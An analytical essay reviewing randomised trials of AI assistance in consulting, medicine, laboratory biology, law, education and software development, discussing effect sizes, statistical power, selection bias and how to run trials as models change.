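AISI's *AI and the future of work* comes close to this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a pilot trial with 500 people recruited online, some of whom could use a language model from early 2025. The four tasks represented activities common to many occupations. A dash marks a result that wasn't statistically significant.

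| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | – | – |
| Laying out and specifying equipment | +23% | – | – |
| Organising and planning work | – | – | – |
| Interpreting information for others | – | −42% | +102% |
| All four | +25% | – | +61% |

AISI deserves credit for publishing a row of results in which none was significant. AISI suggests that the planning task showed no gain because it asked for an open-ended strategy, which AI handles less well than questions with definite answers.

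The dashes, however, seem to reflect noise more than small effects. If the four tasks count about equally, an average quality gain of 25% implies that the estimated gains on the bottom two tasks average about 28%, more than on the two with significant gains. The averages for quality and points per minute also imply that people with AI took roughly 22% less time, even though the effect on time wasn't significant. Human and AI graders agreed less about the planning task than about the others, so grading may be one source of noise in that task. AISI calls the results preliminary.

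The table would be more useful with an estimate and an interval in every cell. The example below uses an invented trial with 300 deliverables per group for each kind of task, and shows 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Time saved | Extra defects per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 40% (30 to 49) | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| Fact-finding | −20% (−40 to −3) | +6 (1 to 11) |
| Summarising meetings | 5% (−11 to 19) | −1 (−4 to 2) |

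A firm whose staff spend 30% of their time drafting, 50% on fact-finding and 20% on summaries can work out that using the tool for everything would save about 3% of that time. It should not use the tool for fact-finding, where the tool makes the work slower and worse. For summaries, the last row shows that a saving of more than about a fifth is unlikely and that a modest loss is possible. It doesn't show that the tool has no effect on them.

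### A boundary that moves

One objection to such a table is that it goes out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that their frontier "is not fixed" and that a new model may bring any given task inside it. Their article appeared in a journal in March 2026, almost three years after the experiment (Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). By then few consultants would have chosen to work with GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable, and it would be unwise to steer consultants away from using AI for brand analysis because of a mistake that GPT-4 made in 2023.

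Where mistakes are obvious and do little harm, a firm may do better to give staff the best model and let them find out what it can do, because they soon learn which tasks to avoid. In the brand case, the wrong answers were persuasive, so a consultant might not have learned to avoid the task until much later.

The pattern of gains and losses also appeared in an earlier meta-analysis, published by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and had almost no studies in common with the new one. It too found that people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Better models change which tasks show gains and which show losses, but so far results still differ between tasks.

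A firm may not need a new trial for every kind of task each time a model comes out. If the relative ability of AI and people is the best available guide to where AI helps, the firm can first run the new model alone on a sample of each kind of task, compare its work with what staff produce unaided, and save the expensive trials for tasks where the comparison has changed. The sample should use new tasks, because a model may solve a published one, such as the brand case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in detail, only because it was trained on it.

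## What trials in medicine, biology, law and training have measured and found

The trial that found AI made consultants faster doesn't show whether it would do the same for doctors, because medicine involves different tasks. Trials in each field also need to measure different outcomes. In medicine, the most important outcome is whether patients get better, which takes days or weeks to observe and depends on a lot besides the doctor. Law firms need to count invented citations, since a single one can get a lawyer into trouble with a court. Teachers need to know how well pupils do in exams without AI.

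The help available without AI also differs by field. Doctors have reference works, members of the public have search engines, and beginners in a laboratory have YouTube. An AI tool may be no better than these, even if it is much better than having no help.

### Doctors and written cases

Many medical trials of AI use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. Researchers can score the doctors' answers, and a wrong answer harms no patient. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two such trials with GPT-4.

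In one trial, 50 physicians diagnosed complex cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% for those who had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and 74% for those who had only the usual resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians who used it got little of the available benefit. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

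The other trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested how physicians decide what to do for a patient. It ran from November 2023 to April 2024, with 92 physicians and five cases. The questions had no single right answer, so experts agreed on a scoring guide for each case. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources alone (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about 119 seconds longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

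If every patient took two extra minutes, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would need another 50 minutes a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra points were for. They could have been for catching a dangerous drug interaction that the doctor would have missed, or for a few sensible remarks that would have changed nothing for the patient.

The two trials don't show that GPT-4 helps more with management than with diagnosis. Their estimates differ by only 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6, and the scoring scales may not be comparable.

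Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. Students with a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. In one case, nobody in the control group named it. The students started from a much lower level than Goh's physicians, but the cases and scoring also differed.

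### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial of whether chatbots help people assess medical symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read everyday scenarios, such as a persistent headache. They had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. They were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's.

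Participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between chatbot users and the control group. But chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13).

The models did much better without the participants. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

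| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out details that the model needed. When a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it. The models suggested a little over two conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were right. Participants had no good way to choose between them.

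Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. Testing a chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

The same chatbots might have looked helpful if the control group had had no internet access. The trial also gave participants imaginary symptoms and paid them £2.25, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The models tested date from 2024.

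### Patients in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured outcomes in real patients. It ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. Researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which read their notes as they typed and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 used the same record system with the assistant switched off.

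Research assistants phoned the patients after three and fourteen days. A panel of physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because a patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had AI.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The two results may differ in direction because the researchers randomised officers, not patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where officers with AI saw most of the patients, the raw rates would make AI look less effective than it was.

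Neither comparison shows a clear effect. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and AI probably doesn't reduce them that much. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a range from thirteen fewer to one more. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, preventing a failure costs $8 in model fees. A clinic might reasonably want the assistant at that price, even though the result isn't statistically significant.

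AI had a clearer effect on the officers' notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and found the odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher with AI. Treatment plans and the completeness of the notes improved similarly. Agweyu and colleagues see this as strong evidence of better care, but officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so a better note may partly be the AI's own writing. The trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure.

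The officers also often ignored good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal, and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in fewer than 20% of these cases, and the panel judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. As with the British chatbot users, better advice alone might not have helped much.

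The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare for a useful comparison (14 patients with AI and 17 without). Detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Governments and AI developers worry that AI could teach untrained people laboratory skills that can be misused. In trials that test for this, finding no effect is reassuring, so a trial too small to detect an effect can create false confidence. In most trials of AI at work, too small a sample would only hide a benefit.

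*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 got the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 got the internet with language models blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

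The preregistered primary outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. The table shows this result and the most favourable single-task result, which was for cell culture.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

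The first row has nine successes in total, so it is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The second row's p-value is 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A test for a difference in either direction would give a higher p-value. The third row is significant on the same one-sided test (p = 0.025), but it leaves out people who stopped attending, and AI may have affected who stopped. No other single task showed a significant difference.

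Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need around 320 people in each group to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

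Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, which pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with no effect, but a tripling is unlikely.

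Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture, though those who were struggling may have used it more.

The tasks were separate exercises with materials and equipment provided, so the trial doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out a whole project alone. Newer models or specialised tools could help more, so the trial also doesn't estimate the worst case.

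### Legal work and invented citations

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster on every kind of task but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most.

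Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested two newer kinds of tool in a 2025 trial called *AI-Powered Lawyering*, in which 127 law students did six legal tasks. The students were randomly assigned to use no AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. Both tools improved quality as well as speed. Productivity, measured by combining the two, rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

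Students using Vincent AI produced about as much invented material, such as cases that don't exist, as students without AI, who also produced some. Students using o1-preview produced more, though their analysis was deeper.

A productivity score hides this difference, because an invented case that takes a few marks off a memo may lose a lawyer a client. If a tool saves half an hour per memo but adds one invented citation per fifty memos, it saves no time overall when each invented citation takes 25 hours to deal with. A lawyer could easily spend that long if the citation reached a court. A firm that checks every citation would instead need to subtract the checking time from the half hour saved.

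The participants in both legal trials were students. An experienced lawyer might gain less from a draft, or might notice its faults sooner.

### Performance with a tool and skill without it

Students and junior staff do a lot of work mainly in order to learn from it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of having a tool from its effect on what people can do once it is gone. Write $Y(1,1)$ for a worker's average result on a task if she has used AI up to now and has it for this task. $Y(1,0)$ is her result if she has used AI up to now but loses it for this task, and $Y(0,0)$ is her result if she has never had it. Then

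$$\text{effect with the tool} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{skilling effect} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

An AI tool can have opposite effects on how well people work with it and how well they later work without it. Researchers can measure the second effect only by taking the tool away, and few trials are set up to study such changes. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm.

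In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, pupils who used a plain chatbot scored higher than a control group in practice but lower in a later exam without AI. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part during mathematics lessons. Some practised with the plain chatbot, which was based on GPT-4, and others with a tutor based on the same model but instructed to give hints instead of answers. The control group had only their books and notes. On the practice problems, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutor 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same.

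Even the tutor's very large gain in practice produced no gain in the exam. If the school had judged the two tools by practice scores, it would have concluded that both were excellent. The pupils took the exams straight after practising, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered months later.

### Consultants who borrowed a skill

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, looked for a skilling effect among consultants at BCG. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which were outside their normal work and which ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. The AI group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and got 20 minutes of training on it. The control group got 20 minutes of training on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources.

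Professional data scientists also did the tasks without AI, as a benchmark. On a scale based on the professionals' performance, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Those in the ChatGPT group who already knew some coding matched the professionals in coding and statistics, but the group as a whole fell short of them.

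Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the AI group did better, so they compare AI to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone wears it. The AI group also became worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve.

The control group had practised the tasks too, so the consultants with ChatGPT may have learned something, but not measurably more than the control group. A few hours is also a short time to learn data science. The number of participants is another weakness. The paper describes a trial involving 986 consultants, its abstract gives 573, and only 487 submitted work. If ChatGPT kept weaker consultants from giving up, as Copilot may have done with programmers, the comparison understates how much ChatGPT helped.

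### Three months with patent lawyers

Google's trial lasted much longer. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms that work for Google. Two-thirds could use an unreleased Google writing assistant in their daily work for three months, while the others kept their usual tools. A Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), adds that the assistant changed several times during the trial and came to use Gemini 2.5 Pro as its default chat model.

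The lawyers wrote one patent draft after about ten days and another after about ninety. They also corrected an error-filled draft without using AI. Two outside patent attorneys graded each piece without knowing who had written it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD) of the control lawyers' scores. The 0.32 figure comes from the newsletter The Signal.

| Test | AI allowed? | Completed it (control / AI group) | Advantage of the AI group |
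|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at 10 days | AI group only | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD |
| Draft at 90 days | AI group only | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD |
| Correction at 90 days | Nobody | 29 / 62 | 0.32 SD |

On average, the lawyers who had used AI did better even when working without it. About a third of each group dropped out before the last test, but the rates were so similar that this probably didn't distort the comparison much.

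The finding that attracted most attention was that lawyers with at least seven years in practice did 0.45 SD better on the correction test if they had used AI, while juniors showed no average gain. But juniors had improved more than seniors on the drafts. Autor described AI to Fortune as a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong results and more weak ones among the juniors.

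The evidence for this idea is weak. Only 24 juniors took the correction test, 7 of them in the control group. With groups that small, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 SD, unless the statistical adjustments reduced it a lot. The trial could easily have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or an equally large loss. A trial would need about 155 juniors to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.45 SD. Seven control scores are also far too few to estimate the normal spread of scores.

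The trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), gives a planned sample of up to 350 lawyers. It mentions junior and expert lawyers but not the seven-year threshold. According to Park's summary, the threshold is an industry convention, which makes it less likely that anyone chose it to suit the data.

Other evidence suggests that beginners can learn with AI. The German apprentices who used ChatGPT understood their tasks at least as well as those who didn't. In the podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz describes a later trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better at later stages, after the researchers took it away. It may matter whether the AI gives people material to think about or does the thinking for them. Bastani's trial supports this, because the same model harmed exam results when it gave answers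 but not when it gave hints.

### Comparing the fields

Gains were often clearest on outcomes close to the AI's own output. The Kenyan officers' notes improved more clearly than their patients' health, and the laboratory beginners got further through the steps but did not finish the sequence more often. We would expect this if people pass on only part of what the AI contributes. But treatment failures and completed sequences were rare, so these trials could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. The patent lawyers are an exception, because their advantage was nearly as large without the assistant as with it.

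Beginners often gain most from AI, but not in every trial. The medical students and the weaker law students fit this pattern, but the British public did no better with a chatbot, and the laboratory beginners showed little detectable gain. One possible reason is that students already know enough to describe a problem and judge the answer. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. None of these trials tested this explanation by randomly choosing some beginners to receive the background knowledge first.

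These results can't be ranked to show which field gains most from AI, because each depends on how it was measured. The physicians' 6.5 points depend on how experts allocated the marks. The patent lawyers' 0.38 SD depends on how much the control lawyers differed from one another, so the same improvement would look larger in a more uniform group. Even within the Kenyan trial, a 74% rise in the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and a 23% fall in the odds of treatment failure describe different outcomes, and the smaller change may matter more.

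## Whether trials still work when models change and few will work without AI

Most of the trials described so far tested AI systems that few people would choose today. The BCG consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the Kenyan clinical officers had an assistant built on GPT-4o. It can easily take researchers two years to design a trial, recruit people, wait for the outcomes and publish, and AI companies release several better models in that time.

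Comparison groups are also becoming harder to recruit. A trial of AI against no AI needs people who will work without AI if randomly assigned to, and those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. Better models therefore make old trials out of date and new ones harder to run. METR ran into both problems when it tried to repeat its early-2025 trial with experienced developers.

### METR's second trial

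The new trial began in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for distrusting them. Ten developers from the first trial returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. As before, they listed real tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

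| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is more striking, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time if the top two rows were independent. However, only ten of the original sixteen developers returned, and AI may never have slowed them down as much as it slowed the other six.

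Results can also change between trials for reasons unrelated to AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis of the first trial, assumes that AI's true effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, 95% of repeat trials would give results between 55% less time and 193% more, even if AI didn't improve. This range is probably too wide for a trial that reuses some of the same participants. It is more reasonable for comparing the original sixteen with 47 new participants working on other projects.

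### The tasks and developers that were missing

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, mainly because developers kept some work out of the trial. Some didn't want to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand, even though, at $50 an hour, the twenty hours would have paid $1,000 instead of $100. METR attributes the reluctance mostly to higher expectations of AI, but thinks the pay cut contributed.

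An invented example shows which way this pushes the result. A developer has ten tasks to do.

| Task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| New feature | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The developer's ten tasks take 40 hours without AI and 20.4 with it, so AI saves 49%. But if she is unwilling to build features without AI, she submits only the bug fixes, and the trial measures a saving of 10%. That figure is correct for the tasks she submitted, and recruiting more developers like her wouldn't bring it closer to 49%.

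Tasks that developers submit but never finish cause a similar problem. Suppose she submits all ten, and the coin tosses put four fixes and one feature in each condition. She finishes everything with AI, but only the fixes without it. Her finished tasks then average 2 hours without AI and 2.04 with it, so AI seems to slow her down slightly. METR's adjustment for forecast difficulty would turn this into a saving of 10%, if her forecasts were accurate. Had she finished the feature too, the same analysis would have given 30%. The saving in total hours would have been 49%, but an analysis of logarithms counts a two-hour fix as much as a twelve-hour feature. Some of METR's developers did finish fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

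Time records are also less reliable than they were in early 2025, because developers now set an agent to work on one task and turn to another while they wait. A developer who supervises two agents for an hour and records an hour for each task counts the same hour twice. Recording only the minutes spent writing instructions makes AI look too fast, because switching between tasks also takes effort. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. METR considers these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

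One bias could make AI look better than it is. A developer who has relied on agents for a year may be out of practice at working by hand. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If such a developer has become slower without AI, the trial's estimate of the time AI saves will include that slowdown. This is a reason to be slightly less confident in METR's view that its estimate is a likely lower bound.

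### Whether developers knew which tasks to hold back

METR's explanation also depends on developers being roughly right about which tasks AI helps with. If AI would have saved no more time on the tasks they held back than on other tasks, the estimate wouldn't be biased. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's average effect, so their judgement about individual tasks needs checking.

TFD (2026), a blogger, checked this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, using the forecasts that developers made before each coin toss. Across the whole trial, AI cut the time taken by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, although they still expected too much. On a task forecast to take four hours without AI, for example,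 saving an hour would mean saving 25%, about twice the 12% that TFD found.

The difference between 12% and 5% is weak evidence. TFD picked the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference, and reports no intervals. Developers can also expect to save an hour only on tasks that would take more than an hour without AI, so the comparison may partly be between long and short tasks.

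TFD then made a rough estimate of how much the missing work might matter. If half of all tasks were missing, and AI saved an extra seven percentage points on those, the average saving would rise to about 10%. TFD also supposed that half the developers were missing and that each of them saved 25%, the highest estimate for any one developer. Together, these assumptions give an overall saving of about 20%.

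TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but the true figure could still be higher. Cutting a task from twenty hours to two saves 90% of the time, and if developers held back many such tasks, no adjustment based on the tasks they submitted will recover the true figure.

### What other researchers have run into

Trials outside software development also have problems with participants. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the later version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble in biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and covered sixteen studies, with a median of 110 participants.

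The pills in a drug trial stay the same throughout, but an AI company can change a model in the middle of a trial without telling anyone. The risk is greatest in long trials. One interviewee designed a study around a public model and later found that what was supposedly the same model had begun refusing many more requests. If the company changes the model for everyone at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the new version before others, researchers no longer know what they are testing.

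The interviewees propose that AI companies guarantee access to a fixed model version for as long as a study lasts. This would make results easier to interpret and repeat. But the results would still become outdated, and participants in a long trial would be using a model that their colleagues had already replaced.

Control groups also find it much easier to get hold of AI than to get hold of an experimental drug. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 60 with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, that group averages 90 minutes, and the saving looks like 33% instead of 40%. The interviewees had tried or suggested several ways of preventing this:

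- lending participants restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network
- keeping the two groups apart, for instance by scheduling them at different times
- monitoring the control group and removing people who break the rules
- offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay or facing some other penalty

Removing the rule-breakers is the riskiest of these, because the people who couldn't resist using AI are probably those it helps most, and the AI group still contains people like them. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and use the amnesty to find out how many there were. Bonuses for good results make people work as hard as they would in a real job, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

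A trial's results also depend on how skilled its participants are with AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected novices to gain little from a model at first, and perhaps a good deal more after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill when they recruit, then randomise experienced and inexperienced users separately so that neither arm of the trial ends up with most of the experts. They can also train everyone beforehand, but staff at a firm that hands out licences without training are unlikely to do as well as participants who had a day of it.

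Even if a trial measures skill perfectly, researchers have to specify whether it is meant to answer a question about present or future performance. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now with how well they will do in a few years, once they have learned to use it. Regulators often want to know about the later period, but a trial can only recruit today's users.

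### Testing one model against another

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, reports a pilot of this design. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to minimise the running time of a script that fine-tunes an AI model.

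People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, and participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited it because there was only one task. The result is also a number that a computer can measure. Researchers using this design could try to hide which model each person has, which they can't do when the alternative is no AI.

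The speed-up of 1.8 depends on when the researchers stop timing the work, because most of the improvement in such a job tends to come early. Suppose the script takes 28 minutes to run after eight hours of work with Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 might reach 28 minutes in 4.4 hours, but only get down to 26 minutes by the end of the eight hours. They would reach the same result 1.8 times as fast, but their final script would take only 7% less time to run. The speed-up would matter to a lab that stops work once a script is good enough, while a lab that always uses the full day would care about the 7%.

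Eight hours of active time may also take more than eight hours in total if people have to wait while the model works. And the comparison covered only one task, of a kind where AI can try a change, time it and try again. The results could be quite different for writing a research plan.

The pilot found that people were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed at this task, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast as they would have been on their own. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down enough, Fable 5 might only have brought them back to their unaided speed.

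In principle, researchers could link a series of such trials back to an early one that had a control group without AI and multiply the speed-ups, but the uncertainty would grow with each added trial. If four trials were each as precise as METR's first, the 95% interval around the combined speed-up would run from 27% below it to 37% above. The trials would also need similar people doing the same task, and a task that suited 2023 models may be trivial for 2026 models.

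A faster model doesn't necessarily get more work finished, either. The study of developers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 found that projects accepted about as much of their work after they fell back on Claude Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written account of the paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase. Starting to use a coding agent was associated with a much larger rise in accepted work than moving to a better model. METR's pilot used an older Opus model and measured how well people did one job, so these results don't directly contradict it. But a firm that already uses agents can't assume that a 1.8-fold speed-up on a fixed task will lead it to ship more.

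One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested running such comparisons cheaply at work, using the staged releases that companies already plan. If companies chose at random who got the new product first, the people still waiting would lose nothing they would otherwise have had. They would mostly still be using the previous model, so this comparison too would measure the effect of the upgrade, not of AI as a whole.

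### Shorter trials and longer ones

People who would refuse to give up AI for half of their work may be willing to give it up for an afternoon. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials for this reason, possibly with higher pay. *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, a trial in the AEA's registry, has participants write research proposals in recorded sessions lasting half an hour to two hours. Nobody may use AI in the first round, and the treatment group may use it in the second. The first round measures how well each person works without AI, which makes the later comparison more precise, and the recordings make it hard to cheat.

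A short trial misses anything that takes longer than the session, such as learning which work to give an agent or discovering a fault a week later. As agents get better at finishing two-hour tasks alone, people also have less to do in a trial of that length. A trial made up of tasks the agent can finish alone would be close to a benchmark of the agent.

Short trials tend to be small as well. *Lessons from an AI Sprint* (2025) describes a preregistered three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved manuscripts with or without AI. A trial with two groups of eleven has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 89th percentile. By the time the paper came out, better models than those used in the experiment were already available. The paper proposes holding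 such events regularly, with similar criteria each time, and putting the results in one public dataset.

Assigning people to AI or no AI for the whole study stops them from holding back particular tasks, and lets researchers see what people choose to work on when they always have AI. But it greatly reduces statistical power. METR's second trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If a fifth of the unexplained variation in task times comes from differences in speed between developers, a trial that assigns developers needs about 4.5 times as many of them to be as precise as one that assigns tasks. That is more than 250 developers instead of 57, and about half would have to work without AI throughout.

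*Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, another registered trial, randomises PhD students and junior female economists and lasts about two years. Each person gets an individual access link, which makes the tool harder to share, and the control group is told about a waiting list. Promising later access is a sensible way to keep people from dropping out, though some may put off work until they have the tool. Participants can still use ChatGPT, and over two years most PhD students probably will. The trial could then show whether this tool adds anything to what students already use. That is worth knowing, but we would learn little about the value of AI to research in general.

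### Repeating the same tasks with new people

Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted research groups to build a shared library of tasks. Each group could then use the same tasks whenever a new model came out, without paying to develop its own, and differences between trials' results would be less likely to come from differences in the tasks. The interviewees also suggested asking experts in advance whether the tasks resemble real ones, and scoring the steps within long tasks so that a trial still provides some information when few people finish.

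*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates what this might cost. For each task, researchers would estimate how long a person needs without AI, then time people doing it with the latest model. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post puts at 80 hours of work for an unaided programmer in 2022. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. Using two or three engineers per task would give better estimates, but none of them could have done that task before.

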